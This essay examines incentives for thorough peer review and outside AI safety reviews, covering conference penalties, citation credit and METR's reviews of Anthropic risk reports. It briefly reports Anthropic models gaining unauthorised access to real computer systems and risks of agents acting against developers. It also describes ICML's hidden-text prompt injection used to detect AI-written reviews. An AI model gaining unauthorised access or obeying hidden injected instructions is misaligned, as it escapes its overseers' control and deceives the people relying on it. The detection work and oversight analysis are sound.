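AI conferences depend on reviewers who often submit papers themselves, so organisers can punish a careless reviewer by rejecting the reviewer's own papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, introduced such a rule in 2025. Area chairs, who supervise the reviews for a group of papers, could flag a review as "highly irresponsible". CVPR's examples were a one-sentence review, a review written by AI, and a review that missed a substantial part of the paper. Misunderstandings and unusual opinions did not count. The programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, made the final decision.

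NeurIPS followed later that year with a gentler procedure. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues write in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* that a reviewer whose report was poor would first receive a warning and a chance to improve it. The reviewer's papers might be rejected only if serious problems remained and the chairs confirmed them. Late reviewers also could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished reviewing, so they and their co-authors could lose up to five days of the period for replying to criticism.

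ICML, another large machine-learning conference, penalised a different offence in 2026, the use of AI by reviewers who had agreed not to use it.

| Conference | Reason for rejection | Rejections | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | "Highly irresponsible" reviewing | 19 | 0.15% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | "Grossly negligent" reviewing | 11 | 0.05% |
| ICML 2026 | Forbidden use of AI in a review | 497 | about 2% |

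The penalty was severe for the few who received it. ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for language technology conferences, reports in its notice *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* that CVPR would otherwise have accepted all 19 papers. But careless reviewing is surely more common than the first two rows suggest, because the organisers had to be certain a reviewer had been careless before rejecting months of work, and carelessness is hard to prove. ICML could reject far more papers because it had a mechanical test.

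Only CVPR measured a change in review quality. Ramos, in *CVPR 2025 Insights #1*, reported from the opening session that the share of reviews "below expectations" had fallen from 9% to 6%. The rule may have helped, but the organisers had made other changes at the same time. They had asked many more authors to review unless they opted out, and had tripled the share of reviewers who received an "Outstanding Reviewer" award, from 2% to 6%. CVPR also put a sign announcing the award on winners' posters. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether the rule's threat, the award or the new reviewers made the difference. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports the number of negligence cases but does not measure whether reviews improved.

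Such threats are also better suited to preventing very bad reviews than to producing thorough ones. A reviewer who writes a page of sensible comments is safe, whether or not they tried to reproduce a result. ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that reviewers had to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices. A reviewer could therefore follow every rule without ever looking at the details that support the main claims.

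The organisers have nonetheless extended the penalties. For 2026, CVPR listed factual errors suggesting superficial reading as a sign of an irresponsible review, and warned reviewers that they could lose every paper on which they were an author. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* warned area chairs that they could lose their own submissions or be banned for very poor work.

CVPR's organisers also planned to use reputation privately, by sharing records of each reviewer's lateness and area chairs' assessments of their reviews with the organisers of other conferences. They dropped a plan to reveal reviewers' names to the other reviewers of the same paper, to keep authors from finding out who had criticised them. Private records have an advantage over public ones such as Publons because they inform the people who choose reviewers without exposing a strict reviewer to an angry author. They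 work only if the people who keep them can judge quality and want strict reviews.

Pressure from authors seems to affect what reviewers are willing to say. The NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion. An outside reviewer who spends weeks corresponding with the company under review could soften a published verdict for the same reason.

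### Reviews written by AI

A reviewer who wanted to look thorough used to have to write a long, detailed report, which took time even if the content was poor. Language models can now produce a fluent review of any length in seconds, with specific references to the paper's sections and tables.

ICML adopted two policies for 2026 to accommodate both supporters and opponents of language models in reviewing. One let reviewers use the models to help them understand papers and polish their writing, and the other banned the models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that everybody under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept it.

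To catch violations, the organisers hid text in the PDF of every submission instructing language models to include two particular phrases in the review. A person reading the paper would not see this text. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

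The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used AI in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. They deleted those reviews. Of the reviewers caught, 398 were the designated author-reviewers for submitted papers, and the organisers rejected those papers. The real number of violations was probably higher, because news of the trick spread early in the review period and reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the model's text or removing the hidden instructions. Agarwal and colleagues think the trick may have caught only the most careless users, who gave the model the whole paper and pasted its answer into the form.

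These reviewers had made an explicit promise and risked losing their own papers, but hundreds of them broke that promise in a way that was very easy to detect. The case is evidence about how willing reviewers are to save effort when they think nobody will notice. It is not evidence about whether AI reviews papers badly, because the organisers did not judge the quality of the reviews they deleted, and some may have been good.

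Cheap imitation weakens reputation as a reward. The earlier condition for careful work to pay, q > c/b, assumes that careless work never passes for careful work. If it does so with probability m, then careful reviewers gain only from the difference, and the condition becomes:

q − m > c/b

In the earlier invented example, a thorough review took 35 more units of effort than a superficial one and could earn 80 more units of credit. If readers recognise 60% of thorough reviews and never mistake a superficial one for thorough, thorough work brings a net gain of 0.6 × 80 − 35 = 13 units. If they still recognise 60% of thorough reviews but also mistake 20% of superficial ones for thorough and give them the same credit, the result is (0.6 − 0.2) × 80 − 35 = −3, and a self-interested reviewer will stop checking.

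But AI can also make real checking easier. A reviewer can ask a model to recalculate a company's figures or look for contradictions across a long report, which lowers c. Reviews then become more thorough only if AI reduces the effort of checking by more than it reduces the advantage of having checked. Disclosure rules are one way to preserve that advantage. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers use these tools but requires those who do to attach their own original assessment, though a dishonest reviewer could have a model write that too.

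### Reviewing without an editor

A journal editor chooses the reviewers, reads their reports alongside the paper and decides whether to invite them again. No one does all of this for outside reviews of risk reports. The company, like an author, has reason to prefer praise, and funders often see only the published version. To use *Biology Open*'s combination of advance selection and conditional payment, these reviews would therefore need someone new to act as editor, with access to the company's evidence and no stake in the verdict.

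The conference penalties have no obvious counterpart in reviews of frontier AI safety evaluations. METR does not submit its own risk reports to Anthropic for approval, so there is nothing to reject. Outside reviewers could lose access to unreleased models for careless reviews, but they could also lose it for harsh ones.

NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, so its organisers can compare people who did similar work and identify reviewers who are repeatedly late or superficial. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are too few for this kind of comparison, particularly as they concern different reports and different evidence.

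The tasks also differ greatly in size. *What is open peer review?* cites a 2008 estimate that an average peer review took about four hours. A $250 payment or a sign on a poster may be enough to influence how someone spends an afternoon, but is unlikely to affect whether a team spends another month examining training data. A reviewer would need a salary or a grant for that.

The biases towards length and praise probably do carry over, since neither depends on having an editor or a pool of submissions. Both would favour a long, polite review that accepts the company's conclusions. To guard against this, funders could borrow the method of the invented manuscript and give several review teams a mock risk report with deliberate errors, along with the internal documents needed to find them. They would tell only some of the teams that their reviews would be public. The number of errors each team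 found would measure its thoroughness directly, and comparing the two groups would show whether expecting to be read made teams more thorough.

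## What citations and other measures of reputation record

Many people who award grants and jobs never read a researcher's reviews. They rely on simpler measures, such as how often others cite the researcher or how much attention the work has received. They therefore reward thoroughness only if thorough work raises these measures.

### Citations and the h-index

A citation count is the number of later works that refer to a publication. Most academic institutions consider citations when deciding on promotions, according to *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021). A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their publications have at least h citations each. A researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten publications with at least ten citations each, but not eleven with at least eleven each.

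Citation measures count references regardless of why people cite a work. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that authors choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own research. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, noted that citations reflect a source's usefulness, not its quality. A reviewer who spends weeks confirming a company's figures gives later authors little to cite that isn't already in the company's own report.

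Citations are also very unequally distributed. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles received five or fewer citations within three years, while only 1.3% received more than 50. It also reports that citations do not predict whether other researchers who repeat a study will get the same result.

The h-index is somewhat better for checkers than a plain citation count, because citations above the threshold make no difference. For a researcher with an h-index of 10, a check with 15 citations helps as much as a famous paper with 1,500. But a check counts only if it is a separate publication that the index covers. A reviewer whose question leads a company to correct its report gains nothing on either measure. Even in science, few checks become publications. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of 100 high-impact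 journals in which replications made up 1% of published work.

### Do later authors cite the checkers?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied 80 papers whose experiments other scientists had repeated in three large projects, covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times per year than those that succeeded, and the gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Experts betting on the outcomes had predicted fairly well which papers would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may apply lower standards to interesting results, though they could not test this with their data.

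That finding mostly concerns the people who wrote the original papers. Whether later authors mention a check matters more to the people who did the checking. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology articles that one of the three projects had tried to replicate. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020, most of which challenged earlier papers in the same journal.

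| Later works that cited the original | Share that also mentioned the check |
|---|---|
| Articles citing the psychology studies (von Hippel) | less than 3% |
| Works citing papers that failed to replicate (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) | 12% |
| References in three leading economics journals (Ankel-Peters and colleagues) | 20% |
| Later papers by the economists whose work the comments addressed (Ankel-Peters and colleagues) | 12% |

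The first two figures differ partly because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted any mention of a failure or of mixed evidence, while von Hippel counted only citations of the replication itself.

The economics comments received an average of seven citations a year, compared with 74 for the original papers over the same period. The seriousness of the criticism seemed to make little difference. Ankel-Peters and colleagues read all the comments and judged which ones researchers should always cite alongside the original. Several of the comments they chose had hardly any citations, even though the papers they criticised had many. This is the closest available evidence on whether important checks earn more citations than minor ones.

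Economists seem to know that comments earn little credit. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed everyone who had edited the journal since 1985. One editor, Orley Ashenfelter, believed that comments earn fewer "points" than other publications when universities decide on tenure. Another, Robert Moffitt, suspected that many researchers prefer to criticise a paper in a new paper rather than a comment, because a negative comment usually leads to months of argument with the original authors. Comments fell from more than 10% of the journal's papers in the 1980s to 2–3% in recent years. Low credit may explain the decline, but a third editor, Pinelopi Goldberg, suggested that papers now include more checks of their own and leave fewer questions open.

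A smaller study found a similar gap in fisheries science. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, Jeannette Banobi and colleagues found that seven papers had 2,982 citations between them, while the 24 rebuttals of those papers had 323. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) pointed out that all seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so they were far from typical.

### Problems with these comparisons

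Critics tend to choose famous papers, and almost any publication has few citations by comparison. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* mentions research showing that criticised papers are highly influential. It is fairer to compare a comment with an ordinary paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that papers in two top economics journals averaged between six and ten citations a year, so a comment with seven a year falls within that range. This comparison somewhat overstates how well comments do, because Ankel-Peters and colleagues used Google Scholar, which counts more kinds of documents than the index used for the journal averages.

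Later authors may also have good reason not to cite a comment. They may be citing a part of the original paper that the comment does not dispute, or they may think the critics are wrong. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked both sides, and comment authors were much more likely than original authors to think that researchers should cite the comment.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result also has weaknesses. In the psychology project alone, the gap is small and not statistically significant. The replicators usually repeated only one of a paper's several experiments, so a failure did not necessarily discredit the whole paper. Coupé and Reed (2021) object in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* that some of the papers had only one year of data after the replication, which gave other researchers little time to react.

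Coupé and Reed collected 204 economics studies that had been replicated and, where they could, matched them with unreplicated studies that had similar citation histories. Comparing the two groups, they found no evidence that a negative replication reduced a paper's citations. By contrast, in two studies of biomedical research that they cite, retracted papers lost 65% and 69% of their yearly citations. Readers have to find a replication for themselves, whereas a retraction is the journal's own verdict and appears with the paper, and no one has the authority to issue one for a company's risk report.

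*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) provides the best evidence that researchers respond to failed replications. It followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure was associated with a 14% drop in citations, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the drop grew over time. Other causes, such as criticism of older research methods, may account for some of the drop. Von Hippel estimated a drop of 5–9%, which was not statistically significant, and *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little sign that citations adjusted after 95 replications. Those two samples may have been too small to detect a modest decline.

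Even if Clark and colleagues are right, they have shown only that authors lose citations when their work fails a check. The person who did the checking could correct the literature without becoming known for it.

Authors can sometimes benefit from being careful. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that, between 2013 and 2020, computer models of biological processes that others could reproduce received an average of 3.4 more citations, or about 30%, than those they could not. This may be partly because careful research groups also do more interesting work, but Garfield's view of citations suggests a simpler explanation, that other scientists can build on a model that runs. If so, reviewers of risk reports could earn citations by publishing a test or dataset that others can use.

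*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that researchers still get less professional reward for replications than for original studies, and supports an earlier proposal that researchers cite replications alongside the originals. If AI safety adopted this practice, anyone citing a company's risk report would also cite the outside reviews of it. Reviewers would then get more credit, but a superficial review would gain as many citations as a thorough one.

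### Criticism written as research

Critics can avoid the fate of the economics comments by writing a paper of their own, as Moffitt described. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they disliked. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, and even limited extra data could more than double a model's score on a related test. The paper also recommends ways to run the site more fairly.

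In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues similarly audited benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI agents. The audit, published at the NeurIPS conference, has 26 authors. Citation counts usually credit each author in full, so all 26 benefit from each citation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), for example, cites the audit and examines whether developers can treat scores from different agent-safety benchmarks as a single ranking of how safe models are.

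So critics of AI evaluations can earn academic credit, including for laborious checking such as finding 27 unannounced models, which took more than a close reading of the leaderboard. But both papers offer something later authors can use, such as a general finding about how companies influence rankings or advice on designing a benchmark. A review of one section of one company's risk report is less useful to them, especially once newer models replace the ones it covers.

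The two papers therefore better support the view that citable criticism earns credit than the view that criticism in general does. They are also successful cases. If the same investigators had done the same work and found that Chatbot Arena treated all companies equally, their paper would have been less interesting and probably less cited. Separating the value of checking from the value of a striking result would require comparing equally careful audits that did and did not find serious problems.

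After reviewing several risk reports, an organisation could still publish a paper on the errors that recur across them. The paper might earn the credit that the individual reviews did not, and the prospect of writing it could give reviewers a reason to keep careful notes. But they would not get credit from it for checking claims that turned out to be sound.

### Whose name is on a METR review

METR has made its reviews easy to cite. The pages for its October and November 2026 reviews contain hidden tags that let software identify the title, date and web address, with "METR Blog" where a journal's name would go. Each page also has a reference that readers can copy, labeled "misc", the type for works that fit no other standard category.

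The October reference lists Jurkovic and colleagues as authors, so each of the three can point to the review as their own work, and anyone who copies the reference will credit them by name. The November reference lists METR as the author. The people who did that work can describe it on a CV, but a stranger can't confirm what they contributed.

The lightweight October review relied only on the risk report, while the November one was part of a larger assessment for which Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Individuals therefore got more public credit for the review based on less evidence. Two reviews are too few to show a policy, and METR may have had good reasons for using only its own name. Doing so can protect staff from a company that might later employ them, and it gives donors one long record to judge instead of many short ones.

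*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the announcement of the company's first risk report, lists four authors for the main report and names Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers. It attributes the independent review to METR without naming individuals, so only reviewers who worked for the company received personal credit.

METR has found one way to preserve credit for criticism that a company acts on. In May 2026 it published two versions of its review, one of the risk report as METR first received it and one that allowed for the changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommended reading the first. Readers can therefore see problems that a review of only the corrected text would have missed.

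Citations of METR's reviews could usefully be compared with citations of its best-known research, a March 2025 paper on time horizons that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. No dated citation counts were available for either, though they may exist. A fair comparison would use the same index and count citations over the same length of time after publication, since the paper is seven months older than METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report and twenty months older than the latest. It would exclude METR's citations of itself and count citations in academic papers, policy documents and news articles separately, because the reviews may have more readers in government than in universities.

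Even then, the paper would probably have an advantage because any researcher can use its method. A better test would compare reviews to see whether the more thorough ones had more citations. Experts who did not know the citation counts would rate how much each reviewer had checked. The test would need many reviews by several organisations.

### Reviewer records, votes and press coverage

Some services credit researchers for the reviews they do. Publons, now part of the citation database Web of Science, records reviews done for journals. ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identification number, can list reviews on a researcher's profile if a journal or another member organisation adds them. These records show who never reviews, which discourages people from leaving the work to others. But each review normally counts once, however careful it was. METR spent two months on its first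 Anthropic review. A journal referee could have added dozens of entries in that time, while the METR reviewers might have added none because no journal was involved.

Online forums often let readers vote on posts. Readers can vote in seconds without checking anything, so votes probably reflect agreement with the conclusion and the same liking for long reviews that the NeurIPS evaluators showed. *Article-Level Metrics and the Evolution of Scientific Impact* found that early attempts at voting on scientific papers had failed to catch on, and that the most-commented items tended to be opinion pieces and other front matter, not research.

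Careful criticism can still attract a large audience online. In 2014, scientists quickly discredited a claimed new way of making stem cells. *Emerging trends in peer review* describes how comments on blogs and on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, helped discredit the claim, and reports that the PubPeer comments drew more than 25,000 views. But the claim was extraordinary, and a routine result would not have attracted so many readers. PubPeer also lets people comment anonymously, and those who do cannot build a reputation under their own names.

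Press coverage favours whatever makes the clearest headline. When Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, most coverage led with the company raising its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a disclosure in the report's fourth section as more serious. Anthropic had gone eleven months without applying its filters against biological weapons to conversations with contractors. A count of news stories would mostly have measured interest in the new rating. But the reporter who read further got a strong headline, so the press can reward close reading when it uncovers something alarming.

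Careful newsletter writers can build a reputation over a longer period, because subscribers see their work repeatedly. Mowshowitz discussed individual subsections of the August report, including one on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A reader who checked a few of those discussions against the report could judge how reliable he was and decide whether to keep subscribing. Citation indexes generally do not cover newsletters, so this kind of reputation may count for little at a university.

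### Grants, jobs and return invitations

Besides using public measures, funders and employers can ask former colleagues which people did the checking, or give applicants a report with known errors to review. In a field this small, a private recommendation may contain more information about thoroughness than any citation count. It is useful only if the person giving it saw the work and is willing to be frank.

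Funders may also hear about a review from the company that was reviewed. In a November progress report, METR (2025) listed its first review of an Anthropic risk report among its recent achievements and quoted Anthropic's comments on it. Anthropic knew the reviewers' work well, but a donor who relies on such comments lets the company influence which reviewers get funded.

Being invited back shows that a company was willing to work with a reviewer again, but it need not mean the reviewer was lenient. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for METR to independently review incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. METR had published its critical review of the February report less than four months earlier, so severe criticism had evidently not ended the relationship.

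It is harder to tell whether the criticism helped. Anthropic may have valued METR's rigour, or needed a reviewer whom the public already trusted. METR had also accepted the report's conclusion, and Anthropic might not have invited back a reviewer who rejected it. Information about reviewers whom companies chose not to invite back would help distinguish these explanations, but companies have little reason to publish it.

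## The record of outside reviews at frontier AI companies

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews differed greatly in how much evidence the reviewers saw and how much control Anthropic had over the published text. METR's reputation was at stake each time, so if concern for it determined how hard METR worked, all five reviews should have been about equally thorough.

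| Date of review | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's power over the review | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal critique, test data, written answers and interviews | Could check the text before publication; changed nothing | Risk is low, but some of the reasoning may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Not given in the summary | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak |
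| May 2026 | Section on automated R&D and other internal material | Not given in the summary | Risk is very low, but the report does not adequately support that conclusion |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the August report only | Could veto the review or redact any part; redacted nothing | Risk is probably low, but the report is far from ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Private version of the August report and extensive other data | Could redact any non-public information; the review describes all redactions important to its conclusions | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

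### How the reviewers worked

According to an appendix to METR's 2025 review, Anthropic shared a draft of its report with a small team at METR on 20 August. The team could question Anthropic staff in a joint Slack channel. It also received a critique of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

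METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, since they might notice a false one. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers and might unknowingly contradict them. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

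Checks like these can catch false statements as well as weak arguments, though one interview gives little protection against a company determined to mislead. METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for its models. A reviewer who only wanted to look thorough could have mentioned the interviews without giving their number.

Anthropic checked METR's review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its own report. METR considered their scope, the reasons for them, whether they balanced commercial interests and transparency fairly, and whether they affected any of its disagreements, and found them reasonable. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic disclosed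 in the public report that it had shared an estimate of how much more computing it had used to train Opus 4.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on the risk of harmful actions by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and concluded that there might be more. It acknowledged that it was more confident in its verdict because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR reviewed both versions and recommended its review of the original, as it did again in May.

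In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Most of the criticism concerned the staff survey, which had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and unhelpfully framed questions. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had considered the full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before then.

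Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do the October 2026 review, which they called relatively lightweight, before Anthropic offered METR broader access. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and kept their conclusions. They still criticized the report severely, calling it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

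A severe review is not necessarily thorough. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument by reading the document alone, but usually needs the underlying data to confirm that a claim is true. If donors and journalists take severity as a sign of thoroughness, a reviewer can earn a reputation for rigour without doing the harder work of checking claims against the data.

### Four companies in one month

METR carried out a broader exercise in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies will act against their developers' wishes. The report's conclusions apply to the period from 16 February to 16 March.

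The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

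This arrangement has two advantages over reviewing one company's report. The reviewers choose the questions, so a company can't steer them away from a topic by leaving it out of its report. They can also compare companies' practices, which helps them recognise an unusually weak safeguard. A private report gives the company a full account of the criticism even when the public version has to omit details. But only the company can tell whether its private report was thorough, and it may not want anyone else to know.

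Participation was still voluntary. No Chinese developer took part, and neither did xAI. A developer that expects to do badly has the most reason to stay out, so the companies in such a report may not be typical of the industry.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and promised that Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, hoping to close the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. It was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

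*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it could not veto their conclusions. This arrangement was a considerable change from the terms of the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published five days later.

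Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An evaluator working inside the company can ask more questions, but outsiders still need to be able to judge whether those questions were good.

By the time of the announcement, METR staff had spent two months assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR received no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

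METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before in the main analysis and 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast under other reasonable assumptions. Repeating the calculation this way is one of the better visible signs of care, because it takes extra work and makes the headline result less impressive.

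*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that outside readers could not have found. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

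In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May. Faster work on individual tasks may not speed up the company's production of better models by the same amount.

METR published the assessment on 5 November, together with its fifth review. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of 15 July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

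### What redaction takes from the reader

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for assessing research speed. The company said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Terms that METR had set out in October allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

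These terms prevent silent censorship, because readers know that evidence is missing, roughly what kind it was, and whether it affected the conclusions. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted it well, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. After redaction, a reviewer who spent a week testing those interpretations against one another might publish the same paragraph as one who accepted the first that came to mind. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

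Redaction is also likely to affect the best work most. Information about how quickly a company's research is advancing, and why, is valuable to reviewers for the same reason it is valuable to competitors. The more deeply reviewers investigate, the more of their findings the company may want to keep secret. In the earlier models' terms, the probability q that others can recognise thorough work may be lowest for the part of a review that takes the most effort.

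Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His opinion is informative because he knows the redacted evidence, but he belongs to the organisation under review.

A committee of the British Parliament has since asked to see the full report. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

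A reader with confidential access to the evidence could compare it with the review, which is part of what a journal editor does. MPs would probably need expert advisers to do this. The public would still have to trust somebody's judgement, but no longer only that of METR and Anthropic.

Cotra's argument that evaluators should publish their evidence, rather than ask the public to trust their opinion, is particularly relevant to the November assessment. If METR had been able to publish everything, critics could have repeated its analysis and judged how careful it had been. But Anthropic might then have shown METR less. The company redacted nothing from the October 2026 review, whose reviewers had seen only one document, but redacted a great deal from the November assessment, whose reviewers had seen far more. The 2025 review shows that a company can sometimes give deep access and still redact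 little, but those reviewers were asking more about a model's behaviour than about the pace of the company's research.

### Reviewers whom nobody invited

Some people review risk reports without a contract, confidential access or the company's permission. Their reviews are the most clearly voluntary. The company cannot redact what they write or threaten them with loss of access, because they have no access for it to withdraw.

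Mowshowitz is the most prolific of those discussed here. He reads system cards and risk reports at length for his newsletter, and he also assesses the work of outside reviewers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he summed up the October review by saying that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. He delayed an article on Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing by a day to read most of the filing first.

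Others have written one analysis each. One blogger analyzed the report from a security perspective in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published the day after the report's release. The post already mentioned the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, tries to explain how the report's argument about misalignment fits together.

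Nobody pays these people to review a particular report. Mowshowitz publishes on Substack, where writers can charge for subscriptions, and LessWrong does not normally pay for posts. Some LessWrong contributors have jobs or grants in AI safety, and a good analysis may help them get the next one. Reputation is therefore probably a larger part of their reward than it is for METR's salaried staff, though curiosity and concern about AI may matter more to them than reputation or money.

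Volunteers can check whether a report's conclusions follow from its premises, whether a rating has changed since the previous report, and whether the company has kept its earlier promises. They usually can't check whether the numbers are right. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about an apparent jump in the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, examines whether an unusually large amount of computing power explained the jump, but its author could find no reliable figures for recent models and had to speculate. By contrast, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November assessment and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the company's acceleration.

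Other researchers score companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will test for dangers and respond to any they find. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives several companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index, and has included Chinese developers. Scorers do not need a company's consent, so they can cover developers that would not admit an outside reviewer. They usually work for nonprofits that depend on donations.

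A scorer can tell from the text that a company has weakened a promise, but can seldom tell whether it keeps the promises that remain. Mowshowitz reports a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, over such changes. Calvin complained that the company had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. He also complained that it had introduced a weaker framework with no binding rules for models used only inside the company. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Anyone could read the disputed wording, but checking how Anthropic treats its internal models requires access.

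Amodei's long public reply also shows that critics can get attention from the people they criticise. He wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. But he was replying to a broad criticism of the company's conduct, not to a check of its data.

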